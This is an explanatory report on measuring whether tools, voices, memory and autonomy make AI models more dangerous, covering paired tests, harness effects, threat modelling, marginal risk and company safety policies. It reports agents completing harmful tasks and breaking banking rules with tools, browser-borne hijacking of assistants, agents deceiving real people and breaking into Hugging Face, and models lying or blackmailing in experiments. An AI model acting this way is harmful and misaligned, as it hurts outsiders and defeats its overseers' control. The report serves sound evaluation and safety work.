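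They also removed one part, the rephrasing step, from the finished agent. Clear refusals rose by 13.3 points, but the agent completed harmful tasks in 33.3% of runs, the same as before. The headline figure of 46.6% therefore includes some runs in which the agent went along with a request but failed to carry it out.

The study is small. Thirty runs of ten requests are not 30 independent results, because a model that complies with a request once will often do so again. Each 20-point drop represents six runs, which could come from two requests. The study also tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Its method is more useful than its percentages. Still, its finding that ordinary features of a harness can weaken refusals fits the newer results from chemistry.

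### A comparison that had to find a difference

A study can use a paired design and still compare the wrong things. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two models to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into several payments. Each model received the same prompts and rules with and without a transfer tool. The study reports that violations rose from 0% to as much as 85% when the models had the tool.

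The 0% refers to forbidden transfers, which a model can't make without a transfer tool, so it is not a finding about the models. The study describes such violations as "not applicable by design" in the text-only condition. A model that would break every rule if given the tool would also have scored 0%, so this comparison could only show an increase or no change.

The text-only condition provided some evidence, because Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models gave advice that broke the rules. Llama 3.1 never did, but with the tool it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 85% of cases where the request was ambiguous, so its advice was a poor guide to its actions. Yu and colleagues claim in the abstract that both models complied perfectly in text, but their results for Mistral 7B contradict this. It gave advice that broke the rules in 2% of cases where the user claimed special authority,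 and in 18% of both the complex cases and the emergencies. With the tool, its violation rate in emergencies was also 18%, so the tool had no visible effect on how often it broke the rules in that kind of case.

A fairer version would make a violation possible in both conditions. For example, the text-only model could write a payment instruction for a bank clerk, and the researchers could check whether the amount exceeded the limit. They would also need to test more than two older open models, on more than one task, before drawing conclusions about tools in general.

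#### Attempted and completed violations

Yu and colleagues distinguish attempted violations from completed ones. They ran the tool test in two versions, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that allowed them. An attempt shows what the model would do if the safeguard failed, while a completed violation is closer to the harm that people would suffer. A bank that counted only completed transfers might think its agent was obeying the rules when the software was actually blocking its attempts to break them.

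Their numbers are less convincing than the distinction. They report that Llama attempted violations on 82% of complex requests and completed them on 41%, and they attribute the gap to the block. But the two figures are supposed to come from different versions of the test, and the version that produced the 41% didn't block anything.

The way they counted may explain the gap between attempts and completions. They give a total of 100 cases for this comparison, although each version had only 50. If they pooled the two versions, a model that broke the rules in 41 of 50 cases in each would have an attempt rate of 82% but a completion rate of 41%, because half of the cases came from the version with the block. The gap would then not be evidence about Llama. A clearer test would record whether each attempt succeeded and, if not, what stopped it.

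### A fairer test of tools

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) measured whether models failed to refuse harmful requests, which can happen with or without tools. They tested 11 models that can interpret images on three collections of harmful requests, where each request came with a picture. The tools could enlarge part of a picture, label its contents, read text in it or run code on it. None could send a message or spend money, so any change with tools came from how the models responded and not from new ways to do damage.

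All 11 models refused less often with tools. The average failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, with the smallest increase for GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%) and the largest for GLM-5V-Turbo (38.7% to 51.3%). This effect is much smaller than 85 points, but it's better evidence that access to tools can itself weaken refusals.

Takehi and colleagues then tried to rule out the wording of the instructions as the cause. They tested five commercial models with short and structured prompts, each with and without tools.

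| Instructions | Failure to refuse without tools | Failure to refuse with tools | Effect of tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 22.0% | 25.8% | +3.8 |
| Structured | 22.1% | 26.3% | +4.2 |

The tools made a difference of about four points with either prompt, while the prompt's structure made a difference of at most half a point. A factorial design like this one tests every combination of two or more factors, so it can show whether one factor changes the effect of another. There was little sign of that here, whereas in Chiang and colleagues' experiment the action list mattered only when the goal was in the system prompt.

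They also tested a placebo, a fake enlarging tool that returned the original picture unchanged. Models failed to refuse at almost the same rate with the fake tool as with the real one (34.2% and 34.0%), so using the tool seems to matter more than what it returns. Failures were also more common after several tool calls than after one, but this is weaker evidence because the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that is already going to comply will probably make more calls.

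Adding a tool may change a model's behavior before the model calls it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal is already present when the model can only see that a tool exists. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) lists what an agent's input contains that a chatbot's doesn't: a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and a specification of each tool. A good test of an email tool might therefore include a version in which the model reads the tool's description but can't use the tool. If refusals fall as much in that version as they do with the working tool, the text caused the drop, and the developer may be able to fix the problem without removing the tool.

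A test should also score the replies a model writes without the tool, which is where most of Mistral-7B's harmful answers came from. Nawal and colleagues write the total rate of harm as

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

Granite-3.1-8B, one of seven small models tested, opened a web page for 44.3% of harmful requests, and 68.7% of the replies that followed were harmful. Those replies account for 30.4 percentage points of the model's total harmful response rate of 42.6%. The other 12.2 points, more than a quarter of the total, came from harmful replies the model gave without using the tool.

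### When the scoring creates the difference

A harness can appear to change a model's safety because it changes how the test works, even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests.

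One harness let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer. Each harness lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided before collecting the data that a change of less than two points would be too small to matter, and both results met that standard. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, which small studies often do even when the effect is large. However, the only tools in the loop were a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and the models used one in only about a quarter of the recorded runs, so the result is weak evidence about an agent with email.

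The third harness divided each question into parts, sent these to the model separately and combined the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, partly because most of the questions were multiple-choice and dividing them usually removed the answer options. In a follow-up with 200 questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of five models and none of it for the fifth. A company whose product divides questions this way would still see worse answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that the whole drop came from its model becoming more biased or less truthful.

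Gringras also tried a cruder scoring method that looks for certain words to decide whether a model refused. Using it would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Averages also hid large effects on individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across all models with results on that benchmark was only 0.4 points, so a developer who saw only the average would wrongly expect the harness to make no difference to either model.

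### Getting the best out of a model

A poor harness can make a dangerous model look harmless. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability before measuring it, for example by improving its instructions, giving it better tools, letting it try several times or training it a little further. Without elicitation, a model may fail a task only because the evaluator set it up badly.

The low attack success rate of DrugAgent with GPT-6-Luna may understate its risk. When Lee and colleagues made direct requests, it gave harmful help in only 1.3% of replies, but it explicitly refused in only 8.7%. The other 90% or so did neither. Some of these may have been refusals that the word-based detector missed, and others may have been failed attempts to help. If many were failed attempts, a better harness could turn them into harmful answers.

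Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much a finished model could gain from such improvements. They reviewed tools, prompting, harnesses, methods of choosing between several answers, and further training on better data. Because each had improved scores on different tests, they converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

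compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

The gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the original model and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that performs as well without the improvement. For example, a small model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Its gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, while teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computing power used in its original training.

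Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above five, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They relied on other people's published results, so they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply only to particular tasks. A calculator, for example, won't make a model better at writing. But the low cost means that many people could improve a model after its release, including in ways its developer never tested. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous.

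#### Elicitation in 2026

The choice of harness still matters a lot with much newer models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their harness, but Opus had a larger gap on these tasks than Anthropic's two smaller models.

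The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest harness also had slightly different tools from the other two, so its lower scores on these tasks may not be due to its structure alone. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

Starace also describes how METR handled this problem when it measured time horizons. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the harness for two of the models and less on the others, and it treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds. Most capability scores can sensibly be read the same way, because a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed in that harness with that amount of effort.

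Researchers running a paired test should put the same effort into both versions. If they spend three weeks improving an agent and compare it with a chatbot they set up in an afternoon, some of the difference will come from the extra work. The right amount of effort depends on what they want to know. They should compare the best chatbot and the best agent they can build if they want to estimate what a determined attacker could do. For an estimate of what ordinary customers will experience, they should test both as the company sells them.

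### Tests that need human participants

Automated tests work well when the harm doesn't require anyone's cooperation, as when an agent deletes a file or sends money to the wrong account. They can't determine how much harm an addition causes when the harm depends on what a person believes, learns or does. For example, a voice might make users more attached, a remembered detail might make an argument more convincing, or a tired supervisor might approve a dangerous action. A chatbot might also teach practical biology to beginners, which the laboratory trial tried to measure.

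People also can't take part in a true paired test of learning. A researcher can give a model the same request twice with no memory of the first attempt, but someone who has learned a laboratory technique from a chatbot can't forget it and start again with a search engine. Trials therefore assign different people to each version at random, so that the groups are similar on average. This requires a lot of participants. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a dangerous task without an addition and 10% succeed with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about

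7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

people in each group. The laboratory trial had 153 in total.

Even a randomized trial can change more than the addition it is meant to test. The trial of ChatGPT's voices, for example, changed the wording of the replies as well as the sound.

### Mock-up websites and real ones

Researchers usually test agents in simulated environments so that nobody gets hurt. Chiang and colleagues used mock-ups of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. They suspected that a model might notice the sites were fake and become more willing to misbehave, so they repeated the test on real websites.

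| Result | Mock-up websites | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent clearly refused | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| It refused at some point but still acted | 0% | 23.3% |
| It never refused | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| It completed the harmful task | 33.3% | 3.3% |

The agent refused less often on the real sites, contrary to what the researchers had suspected. It also rarely finished its tasks, probably because real pages are more complicated. The mock-ups therefore made the agent look both more careful and more effective than it was. An evaluator who used only mock-ups and counted only completed tasks would have overestimated the immediate danger. But the agent's trouble with real pages is not a lasting safeguard, because a newer model that can navigate them might complete many of the tasks that GPT-4o only attempted.

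Testing on live websites puts outsiders at risk, as AISI discovered when its agents deceived real people. Chiang and colleagues suggest building more realistic simulations, or testing real websites inside a sandbox. This would keep the complicated pages while preventing the agent's actions from affecting real people.

The requests in a test can be as artificial as the websites. Yu and colleagues designed their bank scenarios as stress tests, combining a transfer tool with ambiguous instructions, false authority or an emergency. They expect violations to be rarer in ordinary use. To estimate how often customers would encounter a violation, a bank would need to replay a representative sample of its own transfer requests, most of which would be routine.

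## How should a claim that an addition is dangerous be judged?

A paired test can show that an addition makes a model give harmful help more often. How many people suffer as a result also depends on who wants to do the harm, what they could already do, and what stands in their way, and the test doesn't measure these. Threat modelling, a practice from computer security, sets out these conditions so that others can check them.

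### Finding the step that limits the harm

A threat model answers five questions. Suppose someone claims that giving a chatbot a telephone voice will increase bank fraud.

1. **Who is the actor?** A small gang with some money and little technical skill.
2. **Who is the victim?** A bank customer who answers calls from unknown numbers.
3. **What is the harm?** She loses her savings.
4. **What are the steps?** The gang has to find phone numbers, hold a conversation with each person who answers, persuade her to send money, and withdraw it before the bank reacts.
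5. **Which step limits the harm now?** If phone numbers are cheap but every conversation occupies a gang member for several minutes, it is the conversation.

An addition matters if it removes the limiting step. It matters little if it improves a step that was already easy. To take invented numbers, suppose that a crime has three necessary steps, two with a 90% chance of success and one with a 1% chance. The chance of completing all three is

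0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081,

or 0.81%. A tool that makes one of the easy steps certain to succeed raises this to only 0.9%. A tool that raises the hard step from 1% to 10% raises it to 8.1%, ten times the original figure.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply probabilities in the same way, estimating each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. To save their experts time, they did not ask how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even a perfect tool could raise the success rate of such a step by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18.

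Some steps have alternatives, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If two independent methods succeed with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one works is

A + B − A × B.

Adding a method that works half the time raises a 90% chance of success to only 95%, but raises a 5% chance to 52.5%. The same tool can therefore be nearly useless to an expert and very useful to a beginner, so a threat model has to specify the actor.

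The limiting step isn't always obvious. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack in which an attacker without a language model rarely manages to move through a large codebase. Cost can also help identify the limiting step. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a study that counts any step requiring at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck and measures how much AI reduces its cost. They prefer to estimate likelihood, which they think applies to more kinds of risk.

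### Why additions combine

Removing one limit often exposes another. Suppose a fraudster spends half his working day talking to people and the other half choosing whom to call and keeping records. A chatbot with a voice could take over the conversations, but he would still have to do the rest, so he could at most double his calls. An agent that chose whom to call and kept the records but couldn't speak would also let him at most double them. If a system did both, his working hours would no longer limit the number of calls.

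Testing either addition alone would miss most of this effect. Murray and colleagues write more generally that a capability may pose too little risk to cause concern on its own, but enough when combined with another capability or affordance. The lethal trifecta that makes data theft possible works this way too. Adding the third element to an assistant that already has the other two is much riskier than adding it to a plain chatbot.

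### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A human fraudster makes 60 calls a day and succeeds in 2% of them, so he averages 1.2 victims a day. An automated caller is half as persuasive, succeeding in 1% of its calls, but it makes 6,000 calls a day and has 60 victims. The bank then delays unusual payments, which gives customers time to reconsider and stops nine in ten of the frauds.

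| Caller | Calls a day | Success rate | Victims without the hold | Victims with the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 2% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Automated | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 6 |

The automated caller succeeds half as often as the human but makes 100 times as many calls, so it has 50 times as many victims. Its success rate would have to fall to 0.02% for it to do no more harm than the human. If a study compared only how persuasive the two callers were, the human would wrongly appear more dangerous.

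The bank's hold prevents 54 frauds a day, but the remaining six are still five times the 1.2 a day that the human managed before the hold existed. To get back to 1.2, the bank would have to stop 98% of the automated frauds. If the hold was already in place when automated calling began, frauds rose from 0.12 to 6 a day, the same fiftyfold increase as without the hold. A defence can therefore greatly reduce the total harm without changing how much an addition multiplies it.

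The example also assumes that the gang can handle 60 successful frauds a day. If it can withdraw money from only ten victims a day, extra calls gain it nothing. People might also become more suspicious as such calls became common. The cost of the calls is less likely to limit the gang. In a role-play experiment, Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of each successful call at between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned the participants.

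### Replacing invented numbers with estimates

The two papers by Murray and colleagues come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Their method calculates risk as

frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm from each success.

The researchers choose a scenario, break it into measurable parts and estimate each part for attackers without AI. They then ask experts how the estimates would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on a benchmark. A computer simulation draws many values from the experts' ranges and combines them, so the result shows the uncertainty as well as an average.

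Later events can contradict a numerical prediction of damage. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded losses barely change, its makers know that something in it was wrong. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to check.

#### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. They divided the effect of AI among four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage from each successful attack.

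They call the increase in the total number of attacks "volume uplift" and the increase in the probability of success "efficacy uplift". For the invented caller, volume uplift is 6,000 ÷ 60 = 100 and efficacy uplift is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5. Because the factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to work out how much each one contributes:

contribution of a factor = ln(its uplift) ÷ sum of the absolute values of ln(uplift) for all factors.

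Volume therefore contributes 4.61 ÷ (4.61 + 0.69), or about 87%, and persuasiveness contributes −13%.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI available in late 2025 increased the risk. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase, because models can already help to personalise emails and gather information about targets. However, the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario, whereas in the calling example all the added danger comes from volume. Under the estimates' assumptions, attackers who made more attempts would attract more police attention and lack the infrastructure to go much further. A real phone fraudster might meet similar limits long before reaching 6,000 calls a day.

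These findings rely unusually heavily on guesswork. Of the 43 human experts the researchers approached, nine took part, and they assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller business. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In the one scenario both assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates also implied that AI reduced the risk in two scenarios, which the researchers attribute partly to how the model expressed its uncertainty.

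Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The breakdown is more useful than the totals because it shows which step people disagree about, and so what to measure next. The same method could compare one model with and without a tool, but these nine scenarios vary the model's benchmark scores instead.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for estimating marginal risk. They wrote it for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but its six steps also suit additions to a chatbot:

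1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, the people who would carry it out, their resources and their method.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm happens without the new technology.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Ask what the technology adds, given that risk and those defences.
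5. **Consider how easily defences could adapt.** A bank without a payment hold might be able to introduce one.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** These include how quickly the technology will improve.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. An incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show on its own that open models make society less safe.

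They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software weaknesses, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. People could already make such images with editing software, but open models required no special skills, could be adapted to depict a particular person, and had safeguards that were easy to remove.

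The judgement about software weaknesses was made in early 2024 on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to recheck that assumption. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm a model will eventually cause, and recommends explicit triggers for a new evaluation. Connecting a model to a powerful tool would be a sensible trigger.

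Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether something should be released. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only risks that somebody has thought of.

#### Many small increases

Whether an addition looks dangerous also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model.

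Suppose that each new version of an assistant raises the risk of some harm by 5%, and that its developer accepts any increase below 10%. Every version passes. After 20 versions, however, the risk is

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times what it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning that small increases can add up to a substantial one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The second baseline rises with every release, so each model can appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

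The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* goes further and rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for recklessness. It points out that a developer can pass a marginal-risk test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add about 10%. The original version also argued that if there are between three and ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total.

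A commenter answered that last argument with a hypothetical calculation. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and that the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe would be

(1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%

with two developers, and

(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

with three. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The post's author conceded that the original argument was too simple, but noted that it is more accurate when the risks are smaller.

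Marginal risk can't be the only test. On the commenter's numbers, a regulator who considered only the 2.88 points of added risk might approve the third developer, although the overall danger would be intolerable with or without that developer.

The usual reply is to set a limit on total risk before measuring marginal risk, as the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* recommends. Aviation already has such limits. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A chatbot developer could compare each new version with the original text-only product as well as with the previous version. This would reveal a gradual increase in risk, though someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

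The reply is sound in principle but difficult to apply. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is harder to measure than marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Marginal risk is therefore the more practical measure for most additions, as long as its users keep the baseline fixed.

A competitor's product is a particularly poor baseline for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second company's chatbot that does the same will harm additional people, because each has its own users. The comparison makes more sense for deliberate misuse, since a criminal who can already use the first product may gain nothing from the second.

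### Limiting the model or defending the target

A developer shouldn't necessarily remove an addition just because it clearly increases a risk. In the calling example, the bank prevented most of the harm without changing the automated caller.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. They think no model can be made impossible to misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a marketer and a fraudster could both ask for the same persuasive email. They accept that refusals can deter casual wrongdoers, but put more trust in email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems, which already work against human attackers. They also warn that restricting AI could leave defenders without tools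 that determined attackers would obtain anyway.

They illustrate this with a phishing attack in which, they say, no single task is inherently malicious. This is convincing for studying public profiles or writing a message, but the final task is to exploit accounts with stolen credentials, which a model could reasonably refuse in almost any context. The argument is also weaker for agents than for text chatbots, because an agent that carries out the whole attack has every step in its transcript, which gives it more evidence of the purpose than a chatbot that writes one email. An attacker could still hide the purpose by dividing the work among several agents.

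#### The case for early limits

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue instead that models are approaching the risk thresholds their own developers defined, and that people must therefore learn to refuse some releases. On this view, a sufficiently dangerous ability justifies limits before anyone has been hurt. The case is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. For example, a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

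*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes limits based on a model's abilities as if-then commitments, under which crossing a threshold triggers safeguards chosen in advance. Murray and colleagues object that these policies measure only the source of a risk and leave out the attacker's behaviour, the target and the route between them, so the policies can't show how much a safeguard reduces the harm.

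Narayanan and Kapoor also consider harm that no user intends. One example is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its users' wishes on an enormous scale. They call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might yet show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with serious decisions, and they expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail those tests.

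The incidents of 2026 suggest that trying a system out in a less critical setting protects people only if the setting contains it. OpenAI discovered that its long-running model was misbehaving during limited internal use and paused the model. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in a test, and that test harmed an outside company.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Despite disagreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor about how unusual AI is, its author thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because defenders need powerful AI too.

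The choice between the two approaches depends largely on the threat. Defending the target works well when every attacker has to pass a step that defenders control and victims can recover from an occasional failure. Bank fraud meets both conditions, since the money has to move through a bank and the bank can refund it, so a defence that stops nine attacks in ten is valuable. A biological weapon partly meets the first condition, because suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, but it doesn't meet the second, so the same success rate would be inadequate against an engineered pandemic.

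### Three claims

#### A human-sounding voice makes chatbots dangerously persuasive

This claim combines at least two threat models. In the first, a criminal wants money or passwords and is limited by the need for human callers. A chatbot's voice removes that limit even if it is no more persuasive than text. Figueiredo and colleagues also cite earlier findings that phone fraud succeeds more often than email fraud. In the second, a campaign wants to change political opinions. It is probably limited by how long people will listen, and a pleasant voice may not help much with that. Speech may even remove some of the advantage the AI had in typed debates.

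On present evidence, the danger from fraud is plausible and has more to do with volume than with persuasion. The claim about opinions is weakly supported. Several findings would raise the estimate:

- people who receive the same words as speech and as text disclose more, or change their minds more, when they hear them
- AI callers do as well as experienced human fraudsters when participants have something real to lose
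- banks record more victims of phone fraud after automated callers become cheap, and not merely more calls.

The estimate of how much danger a voice adds should fall if an email gets the same information out of people, or if payment holds and return calls stop nearly all of the additional fraud. A survey in which listeners find a voice realistic should hardly change the estimate, because many participants in the phone experiment disclosed information even though they recognised that they were talking to a machine.

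#### Browser access makes a safe model unsafe

A claim that an addition is safe also needs a threat model. If the threat is a malicious user, a browser removes no important obstacle, because it mostly fetches pages she could open herself. It may weaken the model's refusals, but the fairest test of tools found an average change of only about six percentage points.

The browser matters much more if the actor is a stranger who wants to control someone else's assistant. His main obstacle is getting his text in front of the model, and a browser removes that obstacle whenever the assistant visits a page he can edit. The browser may also complete the lethal trifecta.

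The effect also depends on the model. Yu and colleagues tested two models in a simulated bank, where the tool made payments rather than opening web pages. On ordinary requests, with no pressure or ambiguity, Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 63% of cases and Mistral 7B in none. So it can't be true of tools in general that they make a safe model unsafe.

The estimate for a particular product should rise if independent testers can take over the browser with all its safeguards running, especially while the user is logged in to her accounts. It should also rise if investigators confirm thefts from ordinary customers. It should fall if attackers who can adapt and try hundreds of times still fail, or if the browser runs without access to the user's accounts.

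#### Autonomy turns a helpful assistant into a threat

This claim is the hardest to judge, because the assistant itself may be the actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American policy institute CSIS, warns that reports of models lying or blackmailing people are easy to misread. Many come from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave a model conflicting instructions or threatened to shut it down. Such an experiment gives little evidence of how likely a model is to misbehave while booking a plumber.

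The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody had planned the attacks on outsiders. But the tests in which they happened were unusual in other ways, and some models behaved much worse than others. Autonomy removes the person who might have stopped a harmful action, but this matters only if the model attempts one and nothing else blocks it. For a household assistant with access to one email account, the account's permissions may limit harm more than the owner's attention does.

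A company could test the claim directly by randomly assigning users to two groups and giving both the same agent and tasks. One group would approve or reject each important action, and the other would only read the log afterwards. The estimate of the danger should rise if serious harm is much more common in the second group, and rise further if agents hide what they did or many of them make the same mistake at once. It should fall if the two groups do equally well, or if permissions and spending limits stop the actions that a person would have rejected.

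A clean record is reassuring only if it is long. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious incident, the 95% upper limit on its true incident rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 clean tasks, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 serious incidents per million tasks. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tasks, recorded in logs the agent could not have altered.

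## How do developers and regulators decide whether an addition is safe to release?

A developer must decide whether to release a model long before anyone has recorded three million tasks without incident. For the most serious harms, the largest companies rely on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, defines these as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and strengthens the safeguards if the model has it.

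This system was built around new models, but many additions change only the harness. A useful question about each policy is therefore whether adding a tool, a voice or a memory to an unchanged model would require the company to do a new assessment.

### Three company frameworks

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A "High" ability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a "Critical" one creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. For example, a model is High in biology if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

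The process has four main steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests. It sets scores in advance that would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results in a Capabilities Report. It can ask for slower and more thorough work, such as expert testing or a laboratory study.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen and what would prevent each one.
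4. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. A committee of the board oversees them.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

OpenAI applies this process to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", and gives significant new features as an example. A new tool can therefore require an assessment even if the weights stay the same. But the change must have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that the existing safeguards don't address, and the earlier reports must no longer reasonably apply. Connecting the tenant's assistant to her email would almost certainly not require an assessment.

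Many of the more powerful tools might not qualify either, because OpenAI tries to allow for them in the original tests. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, in the best harness available. One of its Critical thresholds for cybersecurity describes a "tool-augmented model", and one for biology describes a model that someone could connect to laboratory equipment. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, these thresholds cover more than the model's contextual capabilities. If OpenAI has already tested a model with a good code interpreter, giving customers the same interpreter shouldn't change the result. But the tests account for a tool only if the testers thought of it and got the best out of it.

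An addition may affect the case for a model's safeguards more than its results on capability tests. OpenAI accepts the argument that a capable model is safe because it "lacks access to output channels or mechanisms to persist" for long enough to do the harm. A tool could provide an output channel and a memory could help the model persist, so either could invalidate a Safeguards Report that relied on this argument. However, OpenAI requires these reports only for models that have reached a threshold.

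#### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, requires a Risk Report on all of the company's publicly available models every three to six months, rather than a full report for every release. Between reports, Anthropic separately analyses any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed for the relevant risks. It also analyses a model used inside the company if that model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

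Adding a voice or memory would rarely make a model significantly more capable in this sense. Adding a tool might, but Anthropic would decide whether it had. If Anthropic decided that the model was not significantly more capable, it could wait until the next scheduled report to consider the addition.

One of the policy's four thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. A model with those abilities could cross this threshold because a company gave it more access, even if it had become no more capable. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

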